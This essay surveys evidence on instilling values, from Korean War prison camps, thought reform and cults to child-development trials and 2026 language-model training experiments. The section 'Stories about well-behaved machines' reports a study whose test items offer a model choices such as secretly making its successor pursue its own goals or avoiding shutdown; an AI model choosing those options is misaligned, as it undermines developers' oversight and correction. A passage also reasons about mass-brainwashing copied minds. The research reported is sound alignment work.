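The psychologist Edgar Schein, in *Brainwashing* (1960), described the camps after interviewing men on their way home. Chinese forces had captured most of them in the winter of 1950–51, and more than 40% of the prisoners died of hunger, cold and untreated illness within six months. In the permanent camps, the Chinese separated the officers and sergeants from the rest. They banned any activity they had not organized, including church services, and recruited informers. They delivered only letters that contained bad news or nothing of interest. Prisoners had to attend a daily lecture and then discuss its conclusions. Some of the lectures were crude. In one, the lecturer told the Americans that very few of them owned cars. The captors also gave food as a prize for essays, and the most pro-communist essay always won.

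Between 10% and 70% of the men, depending on the definition, collaborated at least once, for example by signing a peace petition or making a radio broadcast. But Schein found virtually no ideological conversion and called the program "a dramatic failure". In Kelman's terms, the camps produced a good deal of compliance and almost no internalization. Schein thought much of the collaboration came from poor judgment, because men who could not trust their friends had nobody to ask whether a petition was harmless. His 1961 book, *Coercive Persuasion*, describes "brainwashing" as little more than intensive indoctrination.

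The returning men had good reason to hide any sympathy for communism, because the army court-martialed several of them for collaborating. The Chinese army had also largely stopped trying to convert Americans by the middle of 1951, sooner than the legend suggests. In *A Cold Conflict amid a Hot War*, a history of both sides' programs, Qu reports that Chinese commissars expected to find working-class brothers but met prisoners who rallied around the Ku Klux Klan to resist them. The camps therefore show that a clumsy program failed, which is weaker evidence that a skillful one would fail.

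The United States also tried to convert the prisoners it held, with apparently better results. About 14,000 of some 21,000 captured Chinese soldiers went to Taiwan instead of returning to China. But many of them had served in the Nationalist army before the communists captured and absorbed them, and anti-communist prisoners who controlled some compounds beat others or tattooed them with slogans. *The Hijacked War*, a history of these prisoners, describes a last group of 440 men who had registered as refusing to go home but then sought to return to China, 70 of them on two days in January 1954. A prisoner's choice of country can reflect old loyalties and fear of other prisoners as well as new beliefs.

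### Thought reform in prison

The Chinese authorities used more skill in reforming their own citizens and some of the several hundred Western missionaries, teachers and businesspeople they arrested after 1949. Schein divides the process into two phases, "unfreezing" and "changing".

Unfreezing broke down a new prisoner's confidence. Guards put the newcomer in a cell with several Chinese prisoners who had made more progress in their own reform and could advance only if the newcomer did. The cellmates called the newcomer a criminal day and night, for weeks or months. Sometimes the newcomer wore manacles and needed their help to eat and use the toilet.

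The change began when the prisoner noticed that the cellmates meant what they said. They judged guilt by consequences, so a harmless letter describing a trip through farm country counted as economic intelligence for an enemy. A prisoner who started to see the past this way could make a confession that felt sincere, and the cellmates responded warmly after months of abuse.

Schein's account suggests that this process relied heavily on values the prisoners already had. The communists professed unselfishness, peace and service to humanity, which few missionaries would reject. Cellmates pointed out each failure to live up to these ideals, even taking too much room while sleeping. Prisoners' beliefs about China and their own conduct might change completely while their basic values changed rather little.

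Perhaps no more than 50 Westerners went through the full process, and nearly all the apparent successes came from one prison in Peking. Some of them later wondered how they could have believed what they had said. Others wavered between the two sides, and several continued to accept their guilt and try to live by the principles they had learned.

The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton followed a group of these prisoners for longer in *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961). He interviewed 25 Westerners in Hong Kong, many of whom had come straight from prison, and gathered information about them again three or four years later. Only one, a Jesuit whom Lifton calls Father Simon, was still a true convert. Most of the others had become more hostile to communism than before their arrest. Lifton had also heard about scores of other former prisoners and knew of one or possibly two more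 converts among them.

The experience did have lasting effects. Former prisoners still felt fear and guilt, and still argued in their heads with what they had been taught. Many also said they had become more confident and more sensitive to other people's feelings. Lifton thought this might come from surviving an extreme test, so it doesn't necessarily mean they had absorbed any of the program's lessons.

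China expelled most Western prisoners when their sentences ended, so their presence in Hong Kong does not show that they had rejected their reform. The 15 Chinese intellectuals Lifton also interviewed, however, had chosen to leave, and he describes all of them as failures of thought reform. They cannot show how the program affected the great majority who stayed. Schein believed the program had made a strong impression on serious young people, but he also noted that when Mao briefly invited criticism in the 1950s, a wave of it followed.

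Unlike reformed students who stayed in Peking, the Westerners went home to people who considered their new views absurd or treacherous. Schein thought a change would last only if it fitted the person's other values and other people supported it. So Lifton's figure of one convert in 25 measures how well new convictions survive among people who oppose them.

Schein admired how well the Chinese understood small groups but doubted that a handful of converts and some propaganda justified so much effort. He concluded that their methods were not new and could be resisted.

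### One thousand workshop guests

In the 1970s, parents in America and Europe began to fear that new religious movements could indoctrinate people without imprisoning them. The Unification Church, whose members the public called Moonies after their Korean founder, Sun Myung Moon, attracted more suspicion than most. Its converts were mainly young, middle-class and well educated. They gave up their careers to sell flowers in the street, and many married partners Moon had picked for them, sometimes within hours of meeting.

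The sociologist Eileen Barker studied the church by living in its centers for days or weeks at a time. BRIN, a catalogue of British religious statistics, lists questionnaires from 224 members and 217 workshop guests. Barker also tracked the more than a thousand people who agreed to attend a residential workshop in the London area during 1979. In *Stepping out of the Ivory Tower*, Barker (2011) recalls that 90% of them did not join, and that most who did left of their own accord within two years.

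Another of Barker's books, from 1989, gives figures for two more steps. They appear in *Notes on Brainwashing & ‘Cults’*, a collection of excerpts compiled by the essayist Gwern Branwen.

| Stage | Out of every 1,000 workshop guests |
|---|---|
| Attended a workshop in 1979 | 1,000 |
| Had any further involvement | About 100 |
| Joined for more than a week | About 80 |
| Still members in 1981 | Fewer than 40 |

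Other writers give somewhat different numbers. A 1984 review in The Spectator reports that 10% joined for more than a week, while the economist Laurence Iannaccone gives only an upper limit, "fewer than 25%". Both agree with Barker that very few remained, about 4% after two years or 5% after one.

Even the workshop guests were a select group, because most people who visited one of the church's centers never went to a workshop. By the mid-1980s, at least 999 of every 1,000 people who had visited a center in 1979 were not members. Despite constant recruiting, the church remained tiny. Listeners called in to protest when Barker said on the radio that it had fewer than 150 members in Britain.

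*Psychological induction into the large-group* (1980), a smaller American study by the psychiatrist Marc Galanter, gives a better idea of who joined. It tested 104 people during a 21-day series of workshops. After the first two days, 71% dropped out. Those who continued liked the group more and accepted more of its creed than those who left. In the end 9% joined. The people who joined had no stronger beliefs or attachment to the group than those who dropped out late, but they had weaker personal ties outside the group.

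Agreement with the church kept people attending past the first weekend, but it did not determine who joined. Someone with a close family or a partner at home could accept the teaching as fully as those who joined and still leave. The finding rests on only about nine joiners, and Langone, in *Research on Destructive Cults*, suspects bias in Galanter's samples because the church cooperated almost completely. Other researchers sent 100 questionnaires to members of such groups and got no replies.

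Barker (2018) argues in *The Unification Church* that the movement offered young people something they felt was missing from their lives, and that outsiders underestimated the appeal of its religious teaching. The movement promised recruits a part in restoring God's kingdom on earth.

The members' children are the harder test, since they did not choose the church. The church taught that couples blessed by Moon would have children free of original sin, and their parents had given up a great deal for the faith. Barker found that a large majority of the first group to grow up in the movement had left it. Most of the children the Shakers took in also left, whereas most children raised Amish stay.

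### The dispute over brainwashing

Barker's numbers became important evidence in a partly legal dispute. Some parents paid "deprogrammers" to kidnap their adult children and hold them until they gave up their faith, arguing that a brainwashed person could not choose freely. The public tended to agree. *A Social Psychological Critique of "Brainwashing" Claims* cites a survey of one urban county in Nevada, in which 78% of respondents believed in brainwashing and 30% thought it was necessary to make anyone join a religious cult.

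In *Religious Movements*, a review of the research, Barker (1986) observes that the scholars who supported the idea that cults brainwash recruits were mostly psychologists and psychiatrists, while most sociologists rejected it. The supporters had rarely studied current members. They relied on former members, especially those who had been deprogrammed, who condemned their old movements much more harshly than those who had left on their own. By the mid-1980s, both the American Sociological Association and the main scholarly society for the study of religion had agreed to sign a court brief against the theory.

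Singer, a leading supporter of the theory that cults brainwash recruits, argued that the newer groups had improved on the Chinese methods by using affection instead of force. Critics answered that Singer was relying on the reputations of Schein and Lifton, who had studied prisoners, and that even force had converted few people. They also asked why, if affection worked so much better, these groups lost so many members.

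That is a strong objection to any claim that recruitment is irresistible, but some cult critics thought the same figures showed how effective it was. They found it remarkable that nearly 4% of guests were still full-time members two years after a short workshop. By comparison, only about 1% of the people at Billy Graham's revival meetings came forward when he called, and they then went home to their families and jobs.

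The sociologist Benjamin Zablocki and a few colleagues thought both sides were arguing about the wrong stage. In their view, groups use brainwashing to keep members and have little use for it in recruiting. It makes leaving more and more distressing, until members who have doubts can't bring themselves to go. The many people who turned down the Unification Church after a weekend are not evidence for or against this version, because nobody had yet tried to brainwash them.

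Barker also found that most joiners left within two years, so if the church was trying to trap its members, it usually failed. Zablocki could reply that it succeeded with the rest, but people who stay in a group for many years also acquire ordinary reasons to remain. A longtime Unificationist might have a spouse and children in the movement, no recent job and few friends outside. Researchers would have to show that members with doubts found it harder to leave than these circumstances can explain.

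Barker did observe a kind of isolation similar to that in the camps Schein studied. Members with doubts could hardly discuss them with outsiders, whom they regarded as satanic, or with other members, who might feel obliged to report them. They may still follow the rules for years. But if Zablocki is right about why members stay, many long-serving members are merely complying, and their loyalty is weak evidence of how well the group instilled its values.

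Forcing people out of a movement could also backfire. Barker reports that people whose parents had them kidnapped often returned to their movement more fanatical than before. Similarly, Ohio's ban on German lessons seems to have strengthened some families' German identity.

### Jonestown

On November 18, 1978, more than 900 members of the Peoples Temple, an American religious group, died at their settlement in Guyana after their leader, Jim Jones, told them to take cyanide. Gunmen from the settlement had just killed Leo Ryan, a visiting congressman, and four others. A movement that loses many of its recruits can evidently still have members who will die for it.

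It is unclear how many chose to die. Nearly 300 of the victims were under 17, and adults poisoned the babies first, using syringes. According to Barker, several people were shot at as they tried to escape. The community had rehearsed the suicide, so some who lined up may have expected another rehearsal. Adults who had just watched their children die may have drunk the poison for reasons other than belief in Jones.

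Even so, some of the dead probably did act from conviction, but they had been through years of selection. Most Americans who heard Jones preach never joined, most members never moved to Guyana, and those who did had left behind nearly everyone who might have disagreed with him. Isolation could then influence people who were already unusually devoted. The deaths show how far a small group can go after such selection, but they are almost no evidence of what the same methods would do to a person chosen at random.

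### Abducted children and surrendered fighters

From the late 1980s, the Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group in northern Uganda, raided villages and abducted tens of thousands of people, many of them children, more or less at random. In *The Logic of Child Soldiering and Coercion* (2013), the political scientists Bernd Beber and Christopher Blattman argue that commanders want children, even though they fight less well than adults, because children are easier to frighten, indoctrinate and mislead.

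They tested this with a survey of young men from the region, several hundred of whom the rebels had abducted. Those taken as children or young adolescents tended to stay longer than those taken as adults, and more of them recalled feeling loyal to the rebels' leader, Joseph Kony. The raiders seized whoever they found, so the younger and older captives probably differed in little besides age, which makes the comparison much stronger than one between volunteers.

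The survey could reach only those who had come back. The most loyal may have died fighting or remained in the bush, while returned men may have played down their loyalty because their neighbors would hold it against them. Loyalty is also hard to separate from the effects of misinformation. Rebels told captives that the army or their own villages would kill them if they went home, and a boy who believed this had a reason to stay whatever he thought of Kony. Most abductees who survived eventually escaped, and former fighters encouraged others to follow by describing their safe return on the radio.

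After Sri Lanka's army defeated the Tamil Tigers, a separatist group, in 2009, the government put more than 10,000 former members through rehabilitation to turn them away from their cause. They received vocational training, schooling, counseling and family visits. *Deradicalizing Detained Terrorists* (2018), by David Webber and colleagues, compared detainees in the full program with others who received very little of it. Over a year, support for violent struggle fell more among those in the full program. A second study found that former Tigers who had gone home were less extreme than similar Tamils who had never belonged to the group.

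Webber and colleagues explain this by the need for personal significance. They argue that people join violent movements partly to meet this need, and that a trade or a respected place in the family can also meet it. The evidence fits, but nobody randomly assigned detainees to the two groups, so the groups may have differed from the start. All of the detainees answered questions about extremism while held by the government they had fought, and security forces kept watching many of them after release. Their movement had also lost the war and its leaders, which alone might have discouraged them.

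### Age, company and what members gain

Programs may seem to have worked in Uganda and Sri Lanka but failed in Korea partly because researchers measured their effects at different points. Beber and Blattman asked about loyalty during captivity, and Webber and colleagues questioned people who were still in the state's power or close to it. Schein and Lifton met their subjects after the captors had lost all control, which was a harder test.

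Age seems to matter, since the Ugandan evidence compares people of different ages held by the same captors. But early teaching is not enough to keep people committed later. Children raised in the Unification Church learned its doctrine from birth, and most left once they were old enough to compare it with other ways of living.

Isolation also changes beliefs less than its reputation suggests. The American prisoners in Korea were almost completely cut off, and hardly any changed their beliefs. The Chinese broke up every group in those camps, so each man withdrew into himself. In the Peking prison, they placed one unbeliever among several people who appeared to believe. The ideology was the same, but indoctrination worked better in Peking, where the prisoner had somebody to imitate and join. Feir's comparison of Indigenous children in Canadian boarding schools and white households suggests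 the same pattern.

Gwern emphasizes a different factor in his notes, arguing that a conversion typically lasts because the organization gives its members something of value. This would explain why most of the cooperation in Korea ended when the prisoners were released and lost the status that came with it. The Chinese had given cooperative prisoners a peace dove to wear and some freedom of movement, and Schein thought this status meant a great deal to men who had never had any at home. However, the argument becomes circular if researchers treat staying as evidence that members benefited, because then no case could count against it. Galanter's study avoids this problem because he measured people's outside ties before they decided whether to join.

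### Gwern's inference about uploaded minds

Gwern collected this material for the Singularity Institute, an organization concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Some writers expect that engineers will one day "upload" people by copying their brains into computers, and whoever owned the computers might want to make the copies loyal. Gwern's one conclusion about artificial minds was that making the copies loyal would not be as easy as applying classic brainwashing, because classic brainwashing doesn't work.

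This is a fair point about the methods, but the owner of an upload could try them on many copies of the same person, which no prison or church has been able to do. Suppose each attempt at conversion has a 4% chance of success, about the share of Barker's guests who were still members after two years. If the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one in 100 would succeed is 1 − 0.96¹⁰⁰, or 98%. The owner could then delete the copies that resisted and duplicate one that converted.

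The attempts would not be independent, since copies of one person would tend to resist for the same reasons. Barker's 4% is also a rate across different people, some of whom might never convert whatever anyone tried. The owner could still vary the approach each time, or begin with many different people. Low success rates have protected societies from cults largely because persuasion is slow, most people walk away, and a convert cannot be copied.

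## Controlled experiments on people

Nobody randomly assigned cult recruits to workshops or Tamil Tigers to full rehabilitation, so the people who changed may already have been different from those who didn't. Experimenters can avoid this problem by deciding, usually at random, who learns what. Some have passed material from one learner to the next in a laboratory to find out what survives repeated teaching. Others have given children mentors, preschool places or lessons in good character and measured how they behaved afterward.

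### Where a chain of learners ends up

Psychologists call it iterated learning when people learn something from others who learned it the same way. In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) worked out mathematically what such a chain eventually leads to. They studied language, but their reasoning applies to anything one person infers from another's behavior, including a rule of conduct.

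In the model, each learner starts with a prior, which is how probable the learner considers each possible rule before seeing any evidence. The learner then watches the previous person and updates the prior by Bayes' rule, which gives more weight to rules that explain that person's behavior well.

Suppose each person follows one of two rules, to share what they find or to keep it, and acts on that rule 90% of the time. A learner starts out thinking there is a 30% chance that a person follows the sharing rule, and then sees that person share once. The probability of a sharer who shares is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, and the probability of a keeper who makes an exception is 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. The learner should now put the chance that the person is a sharer at 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07), or 79%. If the learner had seen an act of keeping instead, the chance would be 5%.

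Griffiths and Kalish first assume that learners adopt rules with these probabilities, so 79% of those who see an act of sharing become sharers. (People behave roughly like this in many experiments on choice.) The next learner watches the new sharer or keeper, and the process repeats.

| Position in the chain | Chance of being a sharer if the first teacher shared | Chance of being a sharer if the first teacher kept |
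|---|---|---|
| 1st learner | 72% | 12% |
| 2nd | 55% | 19% |
| 3rd | 45% | 24% |
| 5th | 35% | 28% |
| 10th | 30% | 30% |

Both chains end at 30%, which is the learners' prior. The first teacher influences the chain once, while the prior influences every learner in it. Once the chance of each rule matches the prior, it stops changing, because updated probabilities always average out to the prior:

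Σ P(*h* | *d*) P(*d*) = P(*h*)

Here *h* is a rule, *d* is what the learner sees, and the sum covers everything the learner might see. This gives a precise meaning to Sperber's idea that lessons drift towards attractors. In this model, the attractor is the learners' prior.

Griffiths and Kalish warn against assuming that a prior is inborn, because it also reflects limits on memory and what people have learned elsewhere. For example, sharing might die out in a chain of learners because people are naturally disinclined to share, or because these learners grew up among people who didn't.

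### Lines drawn by 288 students

Kalish and Griffiths, with the psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky, tested the prediction on 288 undergraduates in Louisiana. Each student saw a horizontal bar on a screen, guessed the height of a matching vertical bar and then saw the right answer. After 50 rounds, the student made 50 more guesses without seeing the answers. Those guesses became the "right answers" for the next student, who did not know where they came from.

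The experiment had 32 chains of nine students. In eight of them, the first student learned that longer bars went with taller ones. The other 24 chains started with the opposite relationship, a U-shaped curve or random pairs. Earlier research had shown that people find the first relationship the easiest to learn, so the researchers expected the chains to settle on it. By the end, 28 of the 32 had done so, including 20 of the 24 that started with something else. Three settled on the opposite relationship and one never settled.

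This is good evidence that people's expectations can, within a few steps, completely replace what the first person learned. But the students had no reason to care about the answer, and each learned from a single stranger's guesses in one session. Children have far more information to learn from when they learn values.

### When the result fails

The prediction depends heavily on how learners choose. If they always adopt whichever rule seems more probable, everyone in the example who sees sharing becomes a sharer and everyone who sees keeping becomes a keeper. Each rule then passes to the next learner 90% of the time, so the chain ends with a 50% chance of sharing for any prior between 10% and 90%. With a prior below 10%, a single act of sharing would persuade nobody, and every learner from the first onward would become a keeper.

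Learners of this kind can also exaggerate a slight preference. Suppose sharers and keepers behave identically in half of all situations. A learner who sees one of these situations can't tell which rule is being followed, so they adopt the one they already favor, keeping. By Griffiths and Kalish's formula, 92% of learners will eventually be keepers, even if the prior chance of keeping is only 51%. Nearly everyone may therefore follow a rule that people only slightly prefer.

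If learners adopt rules in proportion to their probability, giving each learner more evidence can make the chain take much longer to reach its end point, but it does not change that end point. In the original example, more evidence might mean seeing several acts by the same teacher instead of one.

| Acts each learner sees | Learners in the chain before half the first teacher's influence is gone |
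|---|---|
| 1 | 1–2 |
| 3 | 6 |
| 5 | 20 |
| 10 | About 320 |

Griffiths, Lewandowsky and Kalish (2013) studied this question of speed using mathematics, a simulation and another experiment. With one learner per generation and 25 years per generation, a chain of 320 learners would take 8,000 years. Children see their parents act thousands of times, so in theory a value could be bound to fade eventually and still last for as long as anyone cares about. In my figures, I treat each act as new evidence about the teacher's rule, which overstates the evidence if many acts fit both rules or if the teacher behaves differently in private.

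The result also assumes that everyone has the same prior. *When extremists win* reports simulations in which learners differ, and those with the most extreme biases distort the whole chain. A learner who is almost certain that people keep what they find will ignore a generous teacher, and everyone later in the chain learns from that learner's behavior. Finally, the result assumes that each learner has one teacher, but Griffiths and Kalish show that large populations reach the same end point if learners pick a teacher at random and all teachers are equally influential. People who follow the majority or copy successful people break that condition, which is why the conformist learners in Boyd and Richerson's theory can keep a value that few would arrive at alone.

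### How advice became a prohibition

In a more recent experiment on rules of conduct, Partington, Kamtekar and Nichols (2025, *Norms emerge through iterated learning*) told American adults about an island inhabited by blue Hibbles and yellow Glerks. In one version, participants learned that purple berries are poisonous to Glerks, then wrote what a Glerk parent would tell a child. People in the next group each read one of these messages instead of the original text and wrote their own, and this continued for four groups. In the first study, which had five versions of the story, the researchers analyzed answers from 1,859 people.

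As people passed the messages along, they tended to drop the reasons, leaving only "Don't eat the purple berries." Participants rated their agreement with statements about the berries from 1 to 6. Agreement that eating them was forbidden averaged 3.48 among people who had read only the original text and 4.32 in the fourth group. Agreement that Glerks were punished for it rose from 3.21 to 3.82, although there was nothing about punishment in the original text.

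The same thing happened when the text said only that Glerks found the berries icky. Even when the berries were dangerous to Hibbles but not to Glerks, later groups increasingly thought that Glerks must not eat them. When the chain began with an outright ban, the ban largely persisted, with an average rating of 4.93 in the last group.

So repeated teaching can strengthen a rule as well as weaken it, even when no authority enforces the rule. Partington and colleagues add that a rule may be easier to overturn once people forget the reason for it. However, the participants only reported what they thought Glerks forbade. They did not have to give anything up, and people can believe that a group has a rule without valuing what the rule protects. Partington and colleagues have not yet tested rules such as helping people in need, which are closer to what a state or commune usually wants to teach.

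### A mentor for one year

Trials with children come closer to instilling a value, because they can measure what children do with something they want. In *The Formation of Prosociality* (2020), Kosse, Deckers and colleagues studied several hundred children aged 7 to 9 in Bonn and Cologne. They randomly chose some of the children from poorer families for a program called Baloo and You. A volunteer, typically a university student, met each child about once a week for a year. They cooked, played or went on outings together, and the program had no moral curriculum.

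The researchers measured prosociality, or readiness to help and trust others, by combining how much the children gave away in simple games, how much they said they trusted people, and how considerate their mothers said they were. Two years after the program ended, the mentored children were still more prosocial than the comparison group. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that reviews such programs, describes the effect as small. By the usual convention, a small effect is about a fifth of a standard deviation, which would put the average mentored child ahead of 58% of the comparison group.

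The two-year gap makes this a fair test of internalization, since the children no longer had a mentor to please. Mothers may have judged their children more kindly because they liked the program, but that would not affect the children's own choices in the games. Mentoring might not help every child, however. Kosse and colleagues also found that children's prosociality was linked to the family's social position, the mother's attitudes and how much time and attention she gave the child. A mentor may have supplied something these children lacked, and might add little for a child who already has several attentive adults.

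Later follow-ups of the German program looked at schooling. By ninth or tenth grade, mentored children were 10 percentage points more likely to be in the academic track of secondary school, according to CrimeSolutions. ECONtribute's *Mentoring improves educational outcomes for socially disadvantaged children* (2026), a release about the researchers' recent work, also concerns school tracks. Attending an academic school might affect teenagers' values because it changes whom they spend their days with, but attendance does not show that the mentored children were still more generous.

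### Preschool and ideas of fairness

*The Effect of Early Education on Social Preferences* (Cappelen, List and colleagues, 2020) compared American children who had been randomly assigned at age 3 or 4 to full-time preschool, a training program for their parents, or neither. At age 7 or 8, the children made choices with real rewards.

These choices can separate a child's view of fairness from their concern for efficiency. Suppose one child has earned eight stickers and another two. A child with an egalitarian view of fairness would give them five each, while another might let each keep what they earned. Now suppose the choice is between five each and a split of twelve and three. The second option is more efficient, because it provides fifteen stickers instead of ten, but it is less equal.

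Preschool made the children more egalitarian, while the parenting program made them give more weight to efficiency relative to fairness. Cappelen and colleagues describe the effect of early education as strong, and it was still visible about four years after the children had started.

The two programs moved children's values in different directions, although neither was mainly a course in fairness. Preschool children spend their days sharing toys and taking turns under the same rules as everyone else, which might have taught them to expect equal shares. This is a guess, because the trial tested the whole program and not its separate parts. A more egalitarian child also isn't necessarily willing to give up more for others, since a child who divides things equally between two other children gives up nothing.

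### Lessons in good character

American schools have tried to teach values more directly. The Institute of Education Sciences' *Efficacy of Schoolwide Programs to Promote Social and Character Development* (2010) evaluated seven programs, including Positive Action and Love in a Big World. It followed 6,660 pupils in 84 schools from the start of third grade in 2004 to the end of fifth grade in 2007. Pupils, teachers and caregivers answered questions about the children's social and emotional development, behavior and schoolwork, and about the atmosphere at school.

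*Study Finds Few Benefits in Character Education* (Sparks, 2010) reported on the largest federal study of character education programs up to that time. Schools that received a program taught more about character, but the programs mostly did not improve pupils' behavior or academic performance.

The comparison schools also taught character, but less of it. The Institute of Education Sciences describes these activities as their "standard practice". One of the investigators told the New York school boards' association (NYSSBA, *Study questions effectiveness of character education*, 2010) that schools in Buffalo used common strategies whether or not they were in the study. The trial therefore compared more lessons with fewer, and cannot show what would happen if a school taught nothing about right and wrong.

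The trial covered seven programs and 84 schools, an average of only about a dozen schools per program, including the comparison schools. It could have missed a modest benefit from one of the programs. The overall result is harder to dismiss, because three years of extra lessons from several competing programs should have produced a clear improvement if the approach worked well, and they did not.

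### Rich and poor classmates in Delhi

In 2007, the Delhi government made many elite private schools reserve a fifth of their places for poor children, who paid no fees. *Familiarity Does Not Breed Contempt* (Rao, 2019) studied how this affected their rich classmates. The sample included 1,284 students from 11 schools that had adopted the quota, 595 from four that had not, and 485 from two that adopted it later.

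The quota applied to new classes, so older children in the same schools still had almost exclusively rich classmates. Rao could therefore compare age groups across schools with and without the quota, much as the study of China's textbooks did across provinces. This comparison is weaker than randomly assigning children to classrooms because something else might have changed for the younger children in quota schools. Parents who strongly objected to the quota might also have looked for a school without it, which would have left more tolerant families in the mixed classes.

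Rich students with poor classmates were more generous and egalitarian, more willing to spend time with poor children, and less likely to discriminate against them. One test was a relay race with prize money, in which students might have to choose between a fast runner from a poor family and a slower one from a rich family. The effects on the rich students' schoolwork were mixed and mostly modest.

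Rao attributes the changes to personal contact. Some schools formed study groups by the alphabetical order of first names, so chance largely determined which rich students worked closely with poor ones. That makes this part of the study much more like a randomized trial, and makes it less likely that the changes came from teachers talking more about poverty or from the kind of parents who kept their children in these schools.

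### Instruction compared with contact

These studies suggest that relationships change children more than lessons do. Spending a year with a friendly adult made children more prosocial, and so did sharing a classroom with poorer children, but three years of character education changed little. Feir's finding about Indigenous children in white homes and public schools is consistent with this.

None of the studies directly compared instruction with contact, though, and they differed in other ways. The German mentors worked one-on-one with children from disadvantaged families. Almost none of the German comparison children would have had a mentor, whereas the American comparison pupils had plenty of moral lessons. The studies also measured outcomes differently, and a game with stickers may detect a change that a teacher's report on classroom behavior would not. Instruction clearly can change some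 attitudes, since China's new textbooks shifted students' opinions of their government. But agreeing that officials are trustworthy takes less effort than treating classmates better every day.

The evidence on contact is also limited. Rao's students met poor children who attended the same school and followed the same rules. The students' greater generosity might not extend to a group they had never met, or last in a university or workplace where everybody is rich. Rao measured the students while they still had poor classmates, and the American trial also ended while the lessons were going on. The mentoring and preschool trials had later follow-ups, but even the oldest children were only about 12 when the researchers measured their values.

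That leaves most of a lifetime unobserved. An effect that shrinks by 10% a year would still be at 81% of its original size after two years, and researchers could easily mistake it for a permanent one. After twenty years, only 12% would remain. The family's influence on how religious people are seems to fade similarly between adolescence and adulthood. But early effects can also grow if a generous child makes generous friends, and a follow-up at age 8 or 11 cannot show whether an effect will last, fade or grow.

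## Experiments on language models

Researchers can choose all the text a language model learns from and train the same model twice, neither of which they could do when studying how a child is raised. A team can train two copies on texts that differ in one respect, compare their answers to the same questions, and then train both further to see whether any difference lasts. Several teams ran such experiments in 2026. Some changed the text that a model learned from, and others changed its post-training.

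### Stories about well-behaved machines

People have written a great deal about AI, including science fiction about murderous computers and research on how AI systems might deceive their makers. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) asked in *Alignment Pretraining* whether models misbehave partly because they learn from such text. They trained four versions of a small model from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and learned from about 550 billion tokens, or word fragments.

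The first version learned from ordinary web text. The researchers removed most documents about AI from the second version's text, along with documents about other non-human villains. The third and fourth learned from ordinary text plus millions of machine-written documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faced a difficult choice. The AI chose badly in the documents for the third version and well in those for the fourth.

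The researchers then gave each version 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions. In one question, the model designs its successor and can either make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it follow the model's own. The misaligned option, the one the developers would not want, always brought some advantage, such as more resources or avoiding shutdown.

| Text the model learned from | Misaligned choices, situations covered by the added documents | Misaligned choices, other situations |
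|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text about misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The right-hand column is the better test because the researchers wrote no documents about those situations, so the drop from 40% to 6% can't come from memorized answers. The test is still fairly close to the training, since the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote all the questions from texts about AI safety.

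Random choice would select the misaligned option half the time, so the model trained on ordinary web text had only a slight preference for good conduct. The second version comes closer to testing the effect of writing about people alone, because its training text contained little about AI. When told that it was an AI, it chose the better option about 70% to 80% of the time. This modestly supports the idea that values in human writing carry over to an AI's conduct, although removing the villains from the training text may have helped.

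The researchers then gave all four versions the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When the prompt also told the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the version trained on ordinary text made misaligned choices 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the version trained with extra text about well-behaved AI. This gap of 25 points was down from 36 before post-training, though the earlier test used a slightly different prompt.

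The safety examples in this post-training were mostly about refusing toxic or dangerous requests. Training directly against deception might close more of the gap. Tice and colleagues did not use the heavy reward training that leading companies now use.

After post-training, the version with extra text about misbehaving AI made fewer misaligned choices than the version with ordinary text, which doesn't fit the idea that a model simply becomes what it reads about. The researchers suggest that bad behavior is easier to train out of a model that has a clearer idea of it. They also found that adding documents about well-behaved AI only in the last 1% of training worked nearly as well as spreading about ten times as many throughout.

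The study mainly tests the second reading of the pretraining claim, that a model behaves as if it held human values. The effects it found outlasted later training, which is part of what the strongest reading requires. But the models only picked between two written options, and no reward depended on the choice. Training each version took about 20,000 hours on a high-end chip, so the researchers trained each one once and could not measure how much results vary by chance.

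### Teaching concern for animals

Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, chose a value that AI companies have mostly ignored, so that ordinary safety training would not obscure the effect of their own. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on nearly 3,000 machine-written documents, such as institutional reports, and another on questions and answers with similar content. An AI judge then graded both copies' answers to 26 questions about farming, wildlife, research and other subjects.

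The model trained on documents scored 77%, compared with 40% for the one trained on questions and answers. It also gave more compassionate answers about people, whom the documents had not covered. But when Brazilek and Tidmarsh then trained the models on ordinary instructions unrelated to animals, the advantage disappeared after 5,000 examples.

The comparison between the two methods was uneven. The first model learned from 5.12 million tokens of relevant text and the second from about 0.19 million, because only the short answers counted in the question-and-answer training. The same AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, also wrote the documents and graded the replies, so it may have favored replies worded like its own writing.

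It is also unclear whether the documents taught a value. They described institutions that became more efficient and innovative because they considered animals' welfare, but did not include any claim that people ought to care about animals. A model could learn from them that kindness to animals benefits institutions, which is a factual belief rather than a value. Questions in which kindness clearly costs money and brings no benefit would help to distinguish the two.

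The effect in *Alignment Pretraining* survived millions of unrelated conversations, while this one did not survive 5,000. The most obvious reason is the amount of text. Tice and colleagues added about 5.5 billion tokens, roughly a thousand times as many as Brazilek and Tidmarsh. Brazilek and Tidmarsh also trained only a small set of extra parameters and left the original ones alone, which may have made the change easier to undo. Their result supports the second reading, since the model behaved more compassionately for a while. It counts against the strongest reading, at least for a small amount of text, because the effect faded even though nothing in the later training opposed concern for animals.

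### Models that know only old books

A more drastic experiment replaces all of the training text. In April 2026, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford released a model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court cases (*Introducing talkie*). They also trained a "modern twin" on recent web text, with the same design and amount of computing.

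Similar projects include Ranke-4B and TypewriterLM. *Pretraining Language Models on Historical Text* (2026) introduces TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained only on English text written before 1913. Its developers built a benchmark to test how competent it is, whether its answers fit its period, and whether knowledge of later events has leaked in.

Later information is hard to keep out of the training data, partly because some old books are misdated or have a modern introduction. Talkie's makers filtered out documents that mentioned anything after the cutoff date, but the model can still give some details of the Second World War and the United Nations.

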